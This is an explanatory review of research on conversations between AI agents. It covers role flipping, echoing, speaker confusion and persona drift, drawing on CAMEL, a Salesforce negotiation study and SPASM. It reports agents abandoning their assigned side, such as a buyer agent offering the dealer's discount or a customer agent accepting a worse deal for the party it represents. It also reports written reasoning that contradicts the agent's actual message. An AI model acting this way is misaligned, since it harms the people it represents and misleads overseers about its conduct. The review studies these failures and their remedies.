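# Role Flipping, Persona Merging and Stylistic Convergence Between Conversing AI Agents

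## How two language models are made to talk to each other

An agent-to-agent conversation is one in which a language model writes every turn. A language model is a program that computes which word or fragment of a word (a token) is likely to come next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in answering people's messages. An agent is a model together with the instructions that fit it for one job, and often with software tools such as a booking system. If a developer tells one agent to book a hotel room and another to sell one, their exchange will usually read like a conversation between a traveller and a clerk. Sometimes it goes wrong, and the traveller starts offering rooms to the clerk, the two come to sound alike, or they thank each other until the program running the conversation cuts them off.

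Developers run such conversations partly to test software. *Chat Bot Evaluation as Multi-agent Simulation*, a tutorial from the agent-software maker LangChain, pairs an airline's support bot with a simulated customer who wants a full refund for a trip he took five years ago. *τ²-Bench*, a benchmark for customer-service assistants, also uses a simulated user in place of a person. Researchers also have pairs of agents write training data. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) generated 25,000 conversations for one dataset, and *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) generated 45,000 between simulated clients and the models that advise them. In negotiations, each agent bargains for a different party. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a Salesforce study, staged negotiations over hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. In software development, one agent writes code while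 another directs or reviews it, and in debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question.

When an agent loses its role, the harm differs across these settings. In synthetic data, as Luo and Laban point out, the dialogue no longer matches its specification, so a model trained on it learns from the wrong data. A negotiating agent that starts taking the seller's side may get its owner a worse price. A tester whose simulated customer behaves like a support agent learns little about how the bot handles customers.

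### The turn loop

A program passes text between the two models, which have no direct connection. It sends the customer agent's input to a model, adds the reply to the transcript, and builds an input for the hotel agent that includes the reply. It then sends that input to the hotel agent's model, which may be the same model with different instructions. The program keeps alternating between the two agents in this way until it meets a stopping condition.

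Li and colleagues write the loop down for a pair in which a "user" agent *U* gives instructions and an "assistant" agent *A* carries them out. If *M*ₜ is the set of messages up to step *t*, then

$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1}), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(I_{t+1}, S_{t+1})\}$$

where *I* is an instruction and *S* the solution that answers it. The history *M*ₜ appears in both functions because the model itself keeps no record of the conversation between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide to the interface through which programs call its Claude models, describes that interface as stateless: each request carries the full conversation. (A beta feature now lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes. That changes who stores the transcript, but the reply still depends on all of it.)

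Because of this rereading, long conversations take a lot of computation. Before writing message *k*, a model has to process the *k* − 1 earlier messages, so a conversation of *n* messages requires *n*(*n* − 1)/2 message readings, or 190 for twenty messages and 780 for forty. Li and colleagues stopped their agents at forty messages for this reason.

A chat model expects a message to answer, so the program has to supply one to the agent that speaks first. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), which has two models plan a research study together, uses a neutral kickoff message. Developers also add a stopping rule, because a model replies to every message it receives, even when nothing remains to say. LangChain's program stops when the simulated customer replies with the single word FINISHED, or when the transcript has more than six messages. In the tutorial's sample run, the simulated customer puts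 FINISHED at the end of a paragraph of thanks. Because the reply contains more than that word, the program doesn't stop and calls the support bot again, which produces one more farewell.

### System prompts and chat templates

Each agent's system prompt, the instructions that the program places before the conversation, assigns its role as customer or clerk. In the hotel scenario of Shekkizhar and colleagues, the customer agent must request a king bed and Wi-Fi for one night, stay within a limit of $150, and not reveal its budget. The hotel agent must maximise revenue, push more expensive rooms, and use discounts only as a last resort. Each agent receives the other's messages but not the other's system prompt.

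Some system prompts are longer and have several parts. Those in *Encoded Early, Used Late* combine a persona, a shared task and instructions to write messages of two to four sentences and to disagree where the character really disagrees. At each later turn, the program repeats a short reminder to stay in character.

The system prompt and the messages then have to be combined into a single piece of text, because that is all a language model can continue. A chat template does this. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that the program supplies a list of messages, each with a label (usually "system", "user" or "assistant"), and the template turns the list into one sequence of tokens with special markers between the parts. The template commonly ends the sequence with a marker that opens an assistant turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying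 to it. The markers depend on how a model was trained, so two chat models built from the same base model can need different ones, and using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse.

The application, not the model, assigns the labels, as OpenAI (2024) states in an early specification of how its models should behave. The same document defines "user" as input from end users, or as a catch-all for data that the developer wants to give the model. Anthropic adds that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. The labels therefore mark positions in a text and don't prove that the model wrote an earlier "assistant" message or that a person wrote a "user" message.

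### Two views of one transcript

Suppose that the hotel conversation has run for three messages. The customer agent has asked for a room, the hotel agent has made an offer, and the customer agent has made a counter-offer. There is one transcript, but the program builds two different inputs from it:

| Text | Label in the customer agent's input | Label in the hotel agent's input |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to book a king room for at most $150 | system | absent |
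| Instructions to maximise the hotel's revenue | absent | system |
| Neutral opening cue from the program | user | absent |
| Request for a king room with Wi-Fi for one night | assistant | user |
| Offer of Room 103 at $140, late checkout $20 extra | user | assistant |
| Counter-offer of $145 with late checkout included | assistant | user |

The hotel agent writes next. Its input ends with the counter-offer, labelled "user", followed by the marker that opens an assistant turn. The program then adds the hotel agent's reply to the customer agent's input as a user message, and the customer agent writes its response as the assistant.

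Luo and Laban express this compactly. The program keeps a neutral history of pairs (*s*ₖ, *c*ₖ), where *s*ₖ is the speaker of message *k* and *c*ₖ is its content. For each agent *i*, a function φᵢ replaces the speaker's name with SELF if the speaker is *i* and with PARTNER otherwise, leaving content and order unchanged. LangChain's program achieves the same result more crudely, by storing everything from the support bot's side and swapping the labels whenever it is the simulated customer's turn. If a developer forgets the swap, the customer agent receives a history in which its own requests carry its partner's label.

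Even with correct labels, both agents write in the assistant's position, and each has the other in the user's position. Anthropic says that it trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns. Training of this sort teaches a model to use the assistant's turns to help, with answers, offers, confirmations and questions about what else it can do. This suits a model playing a hotel clerk much better than one playing a guest. The mismatch is visible in LangChain's system prompt for Harrison, a simulated customer, which has to explain to the model that it is "interacting with a user who is a customer support person".

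*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the mismatch matters. It compared assistant models prompted to act as users with models trained on the user's half of real conversations. The assistant models simulated users poorly, and those that were better assistants did worse. User models also turned out better when they were trained from a base model, which has had no assistant training. When a trained user model replaced a prompted assistant in coding and maths conversations, the success rate of GPT-4o, the assistant being tested, fell from 74.6% to 57.4%, presumably because the prompted assistant had made the tasks too easy.

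A model can also write under the user label itself. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) does this to test whether a model can produce a plausible reaction to an assistant's answer. But interfaces such as Anthropic's return replies under the label "assistant", so developers who use them have to relabel the messages instead.

### A role as something the model infers at every turn

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose that a dialogue agent role-plays a character. The model starts from the text alone at each call, and the opening text describes the character. The model computes a likely continuation, which is the sort of thing that such a character would say. That continuation joins the context, and the next one has to fit both the description and everything since. As the conversation grows, it can extend or overwrite the brief opening description,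 which changes the character the agent plays.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. When asked to think of an object, a chat model gives answers consistent with its earlier ones and names an object that fits them all at the end, whereas a person would settle on an object at the start. If the last reply is regenerated, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. They hold that, similarly, many characters are compatible with the text at any point in a conversation, and that each new message narrows or shifts the range. They compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, who has no script and finds out who the character is as the scene goes on.

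In the hotel example, the account implies that only text passes from one call to the next, not a settled identity as a customer. Suppose the customer agent's third message contains something a clerk would say, such as an offer to hold the room. From then on, its input includes, under the label "assistant", an example of it talking like hotel staff, which makes more of the same somewhat more likely. A human partner would probably object, but the hotel agent may not, because it too is continuing a text. In one of the conversations that Shekkizhar and colleagues print, the hotel agent simply confirms the booking.

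This last step goes beyond what Shanahan and colleagues claim. They mainly discuss the base model, whereas the models in agent-to-agent conversations have had further training that makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the rest. I expect this training to make an agent's role more stable if it resembles an assistant and less stable if it does not, but the role-play account alone is not enough to determine how strong either effect is. They also note that the weakness in twenty questions is easy to fix by having the agent write down its object where the player cannot see it. A system prompt similarly keeps the agent's role written in the input throughout the conversation. Agents still lose their roles, so writing the role down does not guarantee that it will influence the agent more than the conversation that follows.

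### The failures and their names

Several things can go wrong in such a conversation, and published papers do not always distinguish between them. The hotel example shows the differences most clearly.

- *Role flipping* is an exchange of roles. The hotel agent asks for a room and the customer agent sells it one.
- *Echoing* needs only one agent to fail. The customer agent abandons its role and takes on the language, viewpoint or aims of the hotel, whether or not the hotel agent changes too.
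- *Speaker confusion* is a failure to keep straight who wrote which earlier message, as when the customer agent treats the $140 offer as its own proposal.
- *Instruction drift* is the weakening of the system prompt's effect as the conversation grows. The customer agent may forget its $150 limit and still be recognisably a customer. If the assigned or default character is what slips, the term is *persona drift*, and two personas that drift toward each other can end up merging.
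- *Stylistic convergence* is a growing likeness in words, grammar or tone. A buyer can pick up all the seller's phrases and still refuse the price.
- A *courtesy loop* is a run of thanks, praise or farewells that continues after the agents have nothing left to do. Both can be perfectly in role.

One of these problems may well lead to another. For example, an agent that has lost track of who said what may well start echoing. But they also occur separately. Li and colleagues saw assistants repeat the user's instructions back without flipping roles, and they list endless goodbyes as a further problem. Fixing one problem also doesn't necessarily fix the others. When Luo and Laban changed how their program presented the history to each agent, human readers no longer found any echoing, but persona drift was only reduced.

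A single label would be most misleading for similarity of style, because some of it is ordinary adaptation rather than failure. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that models adapt to the preceding dialogue, and do so differently depending on which speaker they are standing in for. Counting shared words would not distinguish this adaptation from an abandoned role. The studies of abandoned roles use two other tests, and an agent could pass one and fail the other. Shekkizhar and colleagues have a language model read the whole transcript and decide whether an agent has spoken out of role. Luo and Laban measure drift by asking an agent the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivations before and during the conversation, then comparing the answers.

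## When agents swap or abandon their roles

Li and colleagues described role flipping in 2023, after seeing it in CAMEL, their program in which one agent directs another. A person supplies an idea, such as a trading bot for the stock market, and picks two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. Another model turns the idea into a specific task. The trader, called the AI user, then directs the programmer, called the AI assistant. Both ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo.

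In role flipping, the assistant started giving instructions, and the user sometimes followed them. Li and colleagues also saw repeated instructions, endless goodbyes, and assistants that promised to act ("I will...") and then did nothing.

### The inception prompt

The developers of CAMEL write instructions for the agents only before the conversation starts. After that the agents prompt each other, so Li and colleagues call the opening instructions an inception prompt. They explain several of its lines as remedies for failures they had seen:

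| Failure | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Role flipping | "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" |
| Repeated instructions | No dedicated line, but the assistant must write a specific solution to each instruction |
| Empty promises to act | The assistant must begin with "Solution:" and give specific implementations and examples |
| Endless messages | The user must reply with a single end-of-task token once the task is done |

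The assistant also has to end each solution with "Next request", which keeps the conversation going and returns the initiative to the user. Li and colleagues advise against letting the assistant ask questions, because questions can contribute to flipping. The likely reason is that a user that answers questions is doing the assistant's job.

CAMEL supplements the prompt with rules that end a conversation when the assistant gives an instruction or when the user has given none for three rounds. These rules reduce the amount of bad dialogue in the dataset, but they also make it less useful for studying flipping, since some flips end the conversation in which they occur.

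### How often CAMEL's agents flipped

The prompt prescribes headings, so flips are easy to count. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) searched the CAMEL conversations for flips, counting one whenever the user wrote "Solution:" or the assistant wrote "Instruction:", unless the message contained both. They found flips in 2.94% of conversations, although the prompt forbade them.

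The AI user made every observed role flip. CAMEL stops a conversation once the assistant gives an instruction, so the pattern doesn't show that assistants keep their role better than AI users.

Das and colleagues print two rather different flipped conversations. In one, an accountant directs an actor who is helping with financial reports. The actor promises to enter all expenses into the accounting software. The accountant then apologises for an error in the earlier messages and asks the actor to repeat the last instruction, which the accountant itself had written. The actor repeats it, and the accountant answers its own instruction under the heading "Solution:", copying much of the actor's earlier promise. The actor replies, "Next request, please."

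In the other, a social media manager directs a zoologist, who suggests three guest speakers for a question-and-answer session. The manager then repeats the zoologist's reply word for word, including the claim to speak from "my expertise". The flip lasts one message, because the zoologist moves on to the next part of the task and the manager goes back to giving instructions. The assistant did not take command in either conversation, so the count includes cases that fall well short of a full exchange of roles.

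Messages with neither heading, which Das and colleagues call interruptions, may be a warning sign of a flip. They are often apologies or empty praise, like the accountant's apology. Interruptions appeared in 26.12% of conversations, and 8.22% of those conversations also contained a flip. This implies that nearly three quarters of the flipped conversations had an interruption, and that only about 1.1% of conversations without an interruption contained a flip. When both occurred, the interruption came first 88.8% of the time. Das and colleagues suggest that the assistant's confusing replies trigger the flip. But longer conversations have more room for both events, so some of the association would exist even if neither caused the other.

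### Does the risk grow with length?

Flipped conversations averaged 20.1 messages, against 14.4 for the whole dataset, and flips were rare in the first six messages. Das and colleagues take this as a sign that models find it harder to keep a role as a conversation goes on. The difference in length is weak evidence for that. Suppose that every message carries the same risk *p* of a flip. The chance of at least one flip in *n* messages is

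$$P(n) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each message carries the same 2% risk of a role flip, 11% of conversations flip by message 6 and 33% by message 20, so longer conversations flip more often only because they contain more messages.

A constant risk could even produce the whole gap between 14.4 and 20.1. If the risk per message is small, a conversation of thirty messages is about three times as likely to flip as one of ten, so long conversations make up more of the flipped group than of the dataset. Where conversation lengths have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average length of a flipped conversation is then approximately

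$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

A standard deviation of about nine messages, which is plausible for conversations that can run to forty, would raise the average from 14.4 to 20.1. A role flip may also lengthen the conversation, as it did when the accountant and the actor went through the same instruction twice.

The scarcity of early flips is better evidence. Under a small constant risk, the first six messages would hold about 40% of the flips, since they make up about 40% of an average conversation. Part of the shortage arises because a user can't copy a solution before the assistant has written one. But even if the opening message is excluded, a constant risk would put roughly a third of the user's flips in the first six messages, so the risk is probably lower at the start. Testing whether it keeps climbing after that would require dividing, for each message position, the number of conversations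 that first flip there by the number that reached it without flipping.

Das and colleagues also found a tenfold difference in flip rates between some of the occupations that the AI user played, such as web developer and accountant. Each occupation appeared in 500 conversations, so a uniform rate of 2.94% would mean about 15 flips per occupation. Chance alone might then produce a three- or fourfold spread across CAMEL's fifty user roles, which is less than the difference they found. Average conversation length doesn't explain the difference either. Das and colleagues suspect that models handle some occupations worse than others, but they don't identify what makes an occupation difficult.

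### Negotiations with private goals

CAMEL's agents share a goal, so a role flip wastes time without putting anyone at a disadvantage. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' Salesforce negotiations, each agent has private tools and a private score to maximise. The hotel agent can look up prices and make a booking, and the customer agent can evaluate and save offers.

The customer scores one point for every dollar the price is below its $150 limit and loses one for every dollar above it. It scores another five points for Wi-Fi and three each for breakfast and late checkout. The hotel scores ten points for completing a booking and a tenth of a point for each dollar of profit. Their interests conflict only partly, because an upgrade can be worth its price to the customer and still earn the hotel money.

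Shekkizhar and colleagues tested 66 pairings, matching each of 22 customer configurations with each of three sellers. Some configurations used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. They ran the pairings in hotel booking, car sales and supply-chain procurement, with three versions of the prompt, and collected more than 2,500 conversations. Each conversation ran until the deal was done or each agent had taken twelve turns. A turn could include several tool calls before the agent sent its message.

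In one conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash plays the customer and OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the hotel. The hotel agent says that late checkout would add $20, bringing the price of Room 103 to $160, and asks whether the customer wants to go ahead. The customer agent replies, "I've saved that offer for you", and reads the details of the room back as though the hotel were the guest. It then asks whether it can help with anything else and whether the hotel would like to finalise the booking. The hotel agent doesn't remark on the switch, treats the message as an acceptance and confirms the room at $160.

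If this customer had the instructions printed in the study, it made a bad deal. At $140 without late checkout, it would have scored 15 points: 10 for the price and 5 for the Wi-Fi. At $160 with late checkout, it gets 5 for the Wi-Fi and 3 for the late checkout but loses 10 for the price, for a total of −2.

It is less certain that the customer agent had changed sides. Its job was to book a room on behalf of a person, so "I've saved that offer for you" could be a report to that person, sent to the wrong party. In another hotel conversation, the customer agent's written reasoning refers to what "the user" wants from the booking, but the messages labelled "user" come from the hotel. This reading can't explain a supply-chain negotiation in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was supposed to buy lithium-ion cells. When the seller said it had no details for them in its catalogue, o3 wrote a formal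 proposal to supply 100,000 cells at $3.20 each.

### How the study detected echoing

GPT-4o also served as the judge. When it found echoing, it named the agent and the message where the echoing began. Its instructions described both roles and listed typical signs, such as a customer who says "We look forward to welcoming you".

Human reviewers checked the judge, GPT-4o, on a sample split evenly between conversations it had flagged and conversations it had cleared, and they agreed with it 91.1% of the time. Shekkizhar and colleagues report a sample of 150 conversations, but their percentages fit a sample of 90, in which the reviewers confirmed 39 of the 45 flagged conversations and found echoing in two of the 45 cleared ones. Because the reviewers used the same written criteria as the judge, their agreement shows that GPT-4o applied the criteria much as people would. It does not show whether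 the criteria distinguish a lost role from a misdirected message.

The measured rate also depends on which model judges the conversations. On the same set of conversations, GPT-4o flagged 28.0%, while three other models flagged between 38.3% and 46.2%. The choice of judge can't easily explain differences between customer models as large as those the study found, but the absolute rates could easily be ten points higher with a different judge.

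### How often agents echoed

Echoing rates in the three sales domains ranged from 5% to 70% across customer models. The table shows the models for which Shekkizhar and colleagues give the most specific figures. It also includes a fourth domain, a medical consultation between a doctor and a patient.

| Customer or patient model | Sales domains | Medical consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 15–18% (range for the Gemini 2.5 models) |
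| GPT-4o | 58% cars, 25% hotels, 17% supply chain | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | none |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | none |

Size and general ability don't predict the rate. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the study, echoed much less in sales than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some models' rates varied widely with the kind of sale. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the rates differed by about 43 percentage points across the three kinds.

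Reasoning helped little, even though writing out intermediate steps before answering ought to give a model a chance to notice that it is about to speak as the wrong party. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models without reasoning. More reasoning effort made no difference, with rates of 32.7% at low effort, 32.8% at medium and 32.9% at high. This may be because the written steps mostly concern the task and the score, and rarely include a check on the agent's role. Even when the steps mention the role, the message may not follow it. In another supply-chain negotiation, o3 wrote "As a customer agent" in its reasoning and planned to ask for quotes, but then wrote a supplier's proposal with prices and factory credentials. Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that such reasoning may justify a reply after the fact instead of producing it.

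The three prompts differ in how firmly they state the role. The minimal version only names it. The behavioural version tells the agent to act as someone who needs a room and is looking for the best value. The third, called identity boundary, adds that the agent represents only the customer's interests and is "not responsible for the hotel's business success". Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% with all three, and the OpenAI models gave mixed results. (Making agents declare their role in every reply worked better than any of these prompts, while inserting periodic reminders of identity disrupted the conversation.)

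From this, Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that echoing has deeper causes than poor prompting. Their test has a weakness, because all three versions share the rest of the system prompt, and parts of it would suit a hotel employee better than a guest. The prompt gives the customer agent "flexibility in pricing and room assignments" and bases its commission on its score. Even the title "customer agent" could describe someone who serves customers. These phrases can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed under similar instructions. But removing them might well have helped the models that echoed more often, and the researchers didn't test this.

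Echoing was less common in medical consultations, where patients interpreted their own symptoms. One patient agent, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, says of its own readings, "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like", and the doctor agent thanks it for the details. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's authority and greater knowledge keep the roles apart. That may be right for most of the models, but Llama 3.1 8B echoed more often as a patient than as a buyer. Echoing is also harder to detect here than when a hotel guest welcomes someone to the hotel, because a well-informed patient can discuss test results without leaving the role.

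### When echoing begins

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, with a median of 8. Gemini 2.5 Flash began echoing somewhat earlier, at turn 6.9, and Gemini 2.5 Pro later, at turn 8.9. Conversations with echoing were only slightly longer than those without, at 9.6 turns compared with 8.7.

The timing is more informative than the lengths, for the same reason as in CAMEL. If the risk of echoing were small and constant across turns, the first echo in a conversation of 9.6 turns would come at about turn 5 on average. The actual average, turn 7.6, supports Shekkizhar and colleagues' claim that the risk rises during the conversation.

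Reaching the confirmation stage, rather than length itself, may make role flipping more likely. In the last turns of a negotiation, somebody confirms the price and thanks the guest, which gives the customer agent the most hotel language to imitate. In one conversation between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the customer agent bargains competently, gets the room for $140 with breakfast and late checkout, and gives its name as John Smith. It keeps its role until the hotel agent confirms the reservation, then replies, "You are all set, Mr. Smith!", and welcomes its partner to the hotel. An experiment that varied the number of rounds before the deal could separate the two effects.

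GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 are exceptions and began echoing around turns 3 and 4 on average. They also echoed least, so these averages come from few conversations. Still, an agent can lose its role before a long conversation history has built up.

### Why completed deals hid the failure

Agents completed 93.2% of all conversations, meaning they booked a room, sold a car or agreed on a contract. In the hotel scenario, only the hotel agent has the booking tool, so it can still make a booking when the customer is confused. A confused customer may even make the booking easier by failing to object. A developer who tracked only completion would have missed that an agent spoke for the wrong side in about a third of the completed conversations.

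The judge read only completed conversations, so the 93.2% is not the completion rate of echoed conversations. For the same reason, the study can't show whether echoing makes a deal more or less likely to fail.

The echoing rate also does not measure harm. Mr. Smith's booking counts as echoing, although his agent had already secured a good price. In a car sale, Gemini 2.5 Pro played the buyer and GPT-4o played the dealer, who was asking $36,000 for a car with a backup camera. The buyer, speaking as the dealership, announced that it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer accepted at once and lost $1,000. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that the value of the deals varied widely within a single setup, but a fuller account would compare the scores of echoed and ordinary conversations.

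### Why customers failed more than sellers

The judge attributed more of the echoing to customers than to sellers in all three sales domains. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, which tested 22 customer configurations against only three sellers (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Shekkizhar and colleagues chose these sellers because they performed well and echoed little. A fair comparison would test every model in both roles. Still, GPT-4o, one of those sellers, echoed in 58% of car sales when it was the customer, which suggests that the role matters as well as the model.

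Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute the gap to training, which prepares chat models to serve customers rather than play them. This explanation fits the low rates in supply-chain deals, where the buyer is also a business. It also fits Naous and colleagues' finding that models trained on users' messages keep to the user's role and intent better than prompted assistants.

Some evidence also comes from a model's internal activations. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same dialogues from the user's and the assistant's perspective, and measured how its activations differed. When the model then played users in conversations of 20 to 40 messages, the activation pattern associated with the user's perspective weakened as the conversation went on, under each of four prompts. A customer agent's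 internal representation of its role may thus be weaker by the time the deal closes. But Jeong and colleagues did not count role swaps, and they measured this decline in one fairly small model.

### Newer models

Shekkizhar and colleagues published their study in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1, all of which developers have since replaced. No one appears to have published a rerun of the negotiations with frontier models from 2026. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) covers Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, but it studies changes of character rather than role.

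Luo and Laban came closest to a replication, applying the same definition of echoing to conversations between simulated clients and their advisers, using GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. A language model and two trained people assessed the conversations. Echoing was frequent across the models when the program simply joined the messages into one history, so the failure is probably not limited to sales negotiations. These results don't show how often current frontier models echo, and the older results are a poor basis for guessing. GPT-5 was among the newest models in the Salesforce study and echoed least, but Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed several times as often as the older Llama 3.1.

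## Losing track of who said what

When the customer agent writes a message, it must later treat that message as its own, while the hotel agent must treat it as the other agent's. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so at every turn it has to work out from its input which earlier messages were its own. The label on each message is the most direct clue. Content also helps, since a request for a king bed probably came from the customer agent, and so does style if the two agents write differently. Speaker confusion becomes more likely when the labels are wrong or the other clues are weak, and style is a weak clue when both agents run on the same model.

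### Three mistakes that look alike

An agent may misattribute a message, taking its partner's words for its own or its own words for its partner's. It may speak in its partner's role, as when an agent playing a customer offers the hotel a room. It may also claim its partner's identity or history, as when the customer agent introduces itself as the hotel's clerk.

An agent can make one of these mistakes without making the others. A customer agent could attribute every message correctly and still talk like a clerk because its training favours that manner. It could also mistake the hotel's $140 offer for its own and go on bargaining as a customer. Role and identity mistakes show up in a transcript, but misattribution usually doesn't, so researchers have to infer it from what the agent writes next or from experiments that change the labels.

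A failed remedy from the Salesforce study suggests that a label can affect which text an agent treats as its own. Shekkizhar and colleagues' program added a reminder of the agent's identity to the end of the agent's own last message, under the label "assistant". One customer agent then ended its next message with the same reminder, including the heading. It had apparently treated the program's text as its own writing and continued the pattern.

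### Relabelling the history for each speaker

Luo and Laban designed SPASM, their program for generating conversations, to prevent misattribution. SPASM first builds a random persona from an age, one of 76 occupations, a city, a mood, a manner of speaking and one of 44 topics. A model rejects implausible combinations, such as an 18-year-old student planning a retirement pension, and another model turns each remaining combination into a short description. A client agent plays the person described, a responder agent answers, and a further model determines when to end the conversation.

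Luo and Laban call the relabelling of messages as SELF or PARTNER egocentric context projection. The full procedure is:

1. Store each message with the fixed name of its speaker, client or responder, and never as "user" or "assistant".
2. When an agent is about to speak, make a copy of the history for it.
3. In the copy, replace that agent's name with SELF and the other name with PARTNER. Leave the wording and order alone.
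4. Generate the agent's reply from its system prompt and this copy.
5. Store the reply under the agent's fixed name and repeat for the other agent.

The baseline is ordinary concatenation, in which the program joins the messages into one history with fixed role labels. Luo and Laban's role-label hypothesis is that such labels can't suit both agents. Suppose the responder's messages carry the label "assistant" and the client's carry "user". The client also writes in the assistant's position, so it receives its partner's advice as its own past turns and its own worries as messages from somebody else. The likely continuation is more advice. (Luo and Laban describe the baseline in words but print no example of its input, so the exact labels are a reconstruction.)

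Their example of a failed baseline conversation fits this well. The client says it feels overwhelmed by financial planning and asks how to simplify it. The responder suggests that the client work out its goals or how much it can set aside each month. The client then asks, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?", and adds that a budget might help "you" see where the money is going, though the client is the one with the money problem. The responder agrees that a budget is helpful. Several messages later, the client is encouraging the responder and telling it, "I'm here for you," and the responder thanks the client.

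The client has clearly taken over its partner's role, though it never claims to be the responder. It has probably also misattributed the opening complaint, since it answers that complaint as though someone else had made it.

### Echoing with and without projection

Luo and Laban compared the two methods across all nine pairings of three models, keeping the personas and generation settings the same. Another model, Qwen-max, judged whether any message in a conversation suited the partner's role better than the speaker's. Two trained people made the same judgement without seeing Qwen-max's verdicts.

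| Client model | Responder model | Joined history: people | Joined history: judge | Projection: people | Projection: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 76% | 0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63% | 64% | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-Plus | 57% | 52% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 4% | 0% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 32% | 0% | 22% |
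| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen-Plus | 24% | 20% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen-Plus | GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 8% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen-Plus | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% | 22% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | Qwen-Plus | 19% | 16% | 0% | 7.2% |

With projection, people found no echoing, but the judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of conversations. The judge is probably wrong. Luo and Laban report that on joined histories it had a precision of 97.4% and a recall of 86.1% against the human ratings. These percentages fit a sample of 50 conversations in which 43 contained echoing and the judge flagged 37 of those plus one other. Only seven conversations in such a sample have no echoing, so one false alarm is a rate of 14%. A judge with that false alarm rate could produce most of the flags under projection even if echoing had disappeared.

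The responder's instructions may add to the false alarms. They tell it to react as a peer and avoid structured advice, so the two roles differ less than those of a guest and a hotel. A responder that mentions its own worries is following its instructions, but the judge could mistake it for a client.

The human readers' figure of zero is also open to question. According to the study's text, people read every projected conversation, but according to a table caption, they checked only those the judge had flagged. If the caption is right, any echoing the judge missed went uncounted. Luo and Laban also don't report hiding from the readers which method had produced each conversation. These problems could conceal a few cases, but hardly enough to explain a fall from 82%.

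### A much smaller effect on persona drift

Projection helped less with persona drift. Luo and Laban asked the client what principles guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. They put these questions in separate calls, so that the answers never entered the conversation. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the answer from before the conversation:

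$$\text{Drift}_t = 1-\cos\big(E(A_0),\,E(A_t)\big)$$

Here *A*₀ is the first answer, *A*ₜ the answer at turn *t*, and *E* the embedding. A drift of zero means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

The next table gives the effect of projection as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Negative values mean less drift with projection. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

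| Model playing both agents | Concerns | Emotion | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.30 | −0.75 | −0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.05 |
| Qwen-Plus | −0.38 | −0.41 | −0.11 |

DeepSeek's result for motivation was indistinguishable from zero. The other reductions were statistically significant, but the test used three conversations for each of 50 personas, with settings that made the models almost deterministic. Each persona's three conversations may have been nearly identical, in which case the study had closer to 50 independent observations than 150.

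A client can therefore stop acting as an adviser and still answer questions about its values differently than before. Correct labels can show the model which messages are the client's, but they don't make the client's description more influential than the later conversation.

### How much of echoing comes from wrong labels

The comparison shows that how the history is presented can by itself cause frequent echoing. It is weaker evidence that projection improves on good existing practice. If SPASM turns SELF into "assistant" and PARTNER into "user", the agents get the same input as they would from LangChain's label swap, and a developer who builds a separate history for each agent already has the benefit. A third condition, with the neutral names "Client" and "Responder" in both agents' inputs, would show whether labels cause problems only when they are misleading, or also when an agent simply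 has to find its own name.

Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents each kept a separate, private history of the conversation, and the program passed only the text of messages between them. The code printed in the paper labels an agent's own earlier messages "assistant". It doesn't show the label on the partner's messages, but one customer agent's reasoning refers to the hotel as "the user", as it would if the labels were correct. The agents still echoed, in up to 70% of conversations for the worst models.

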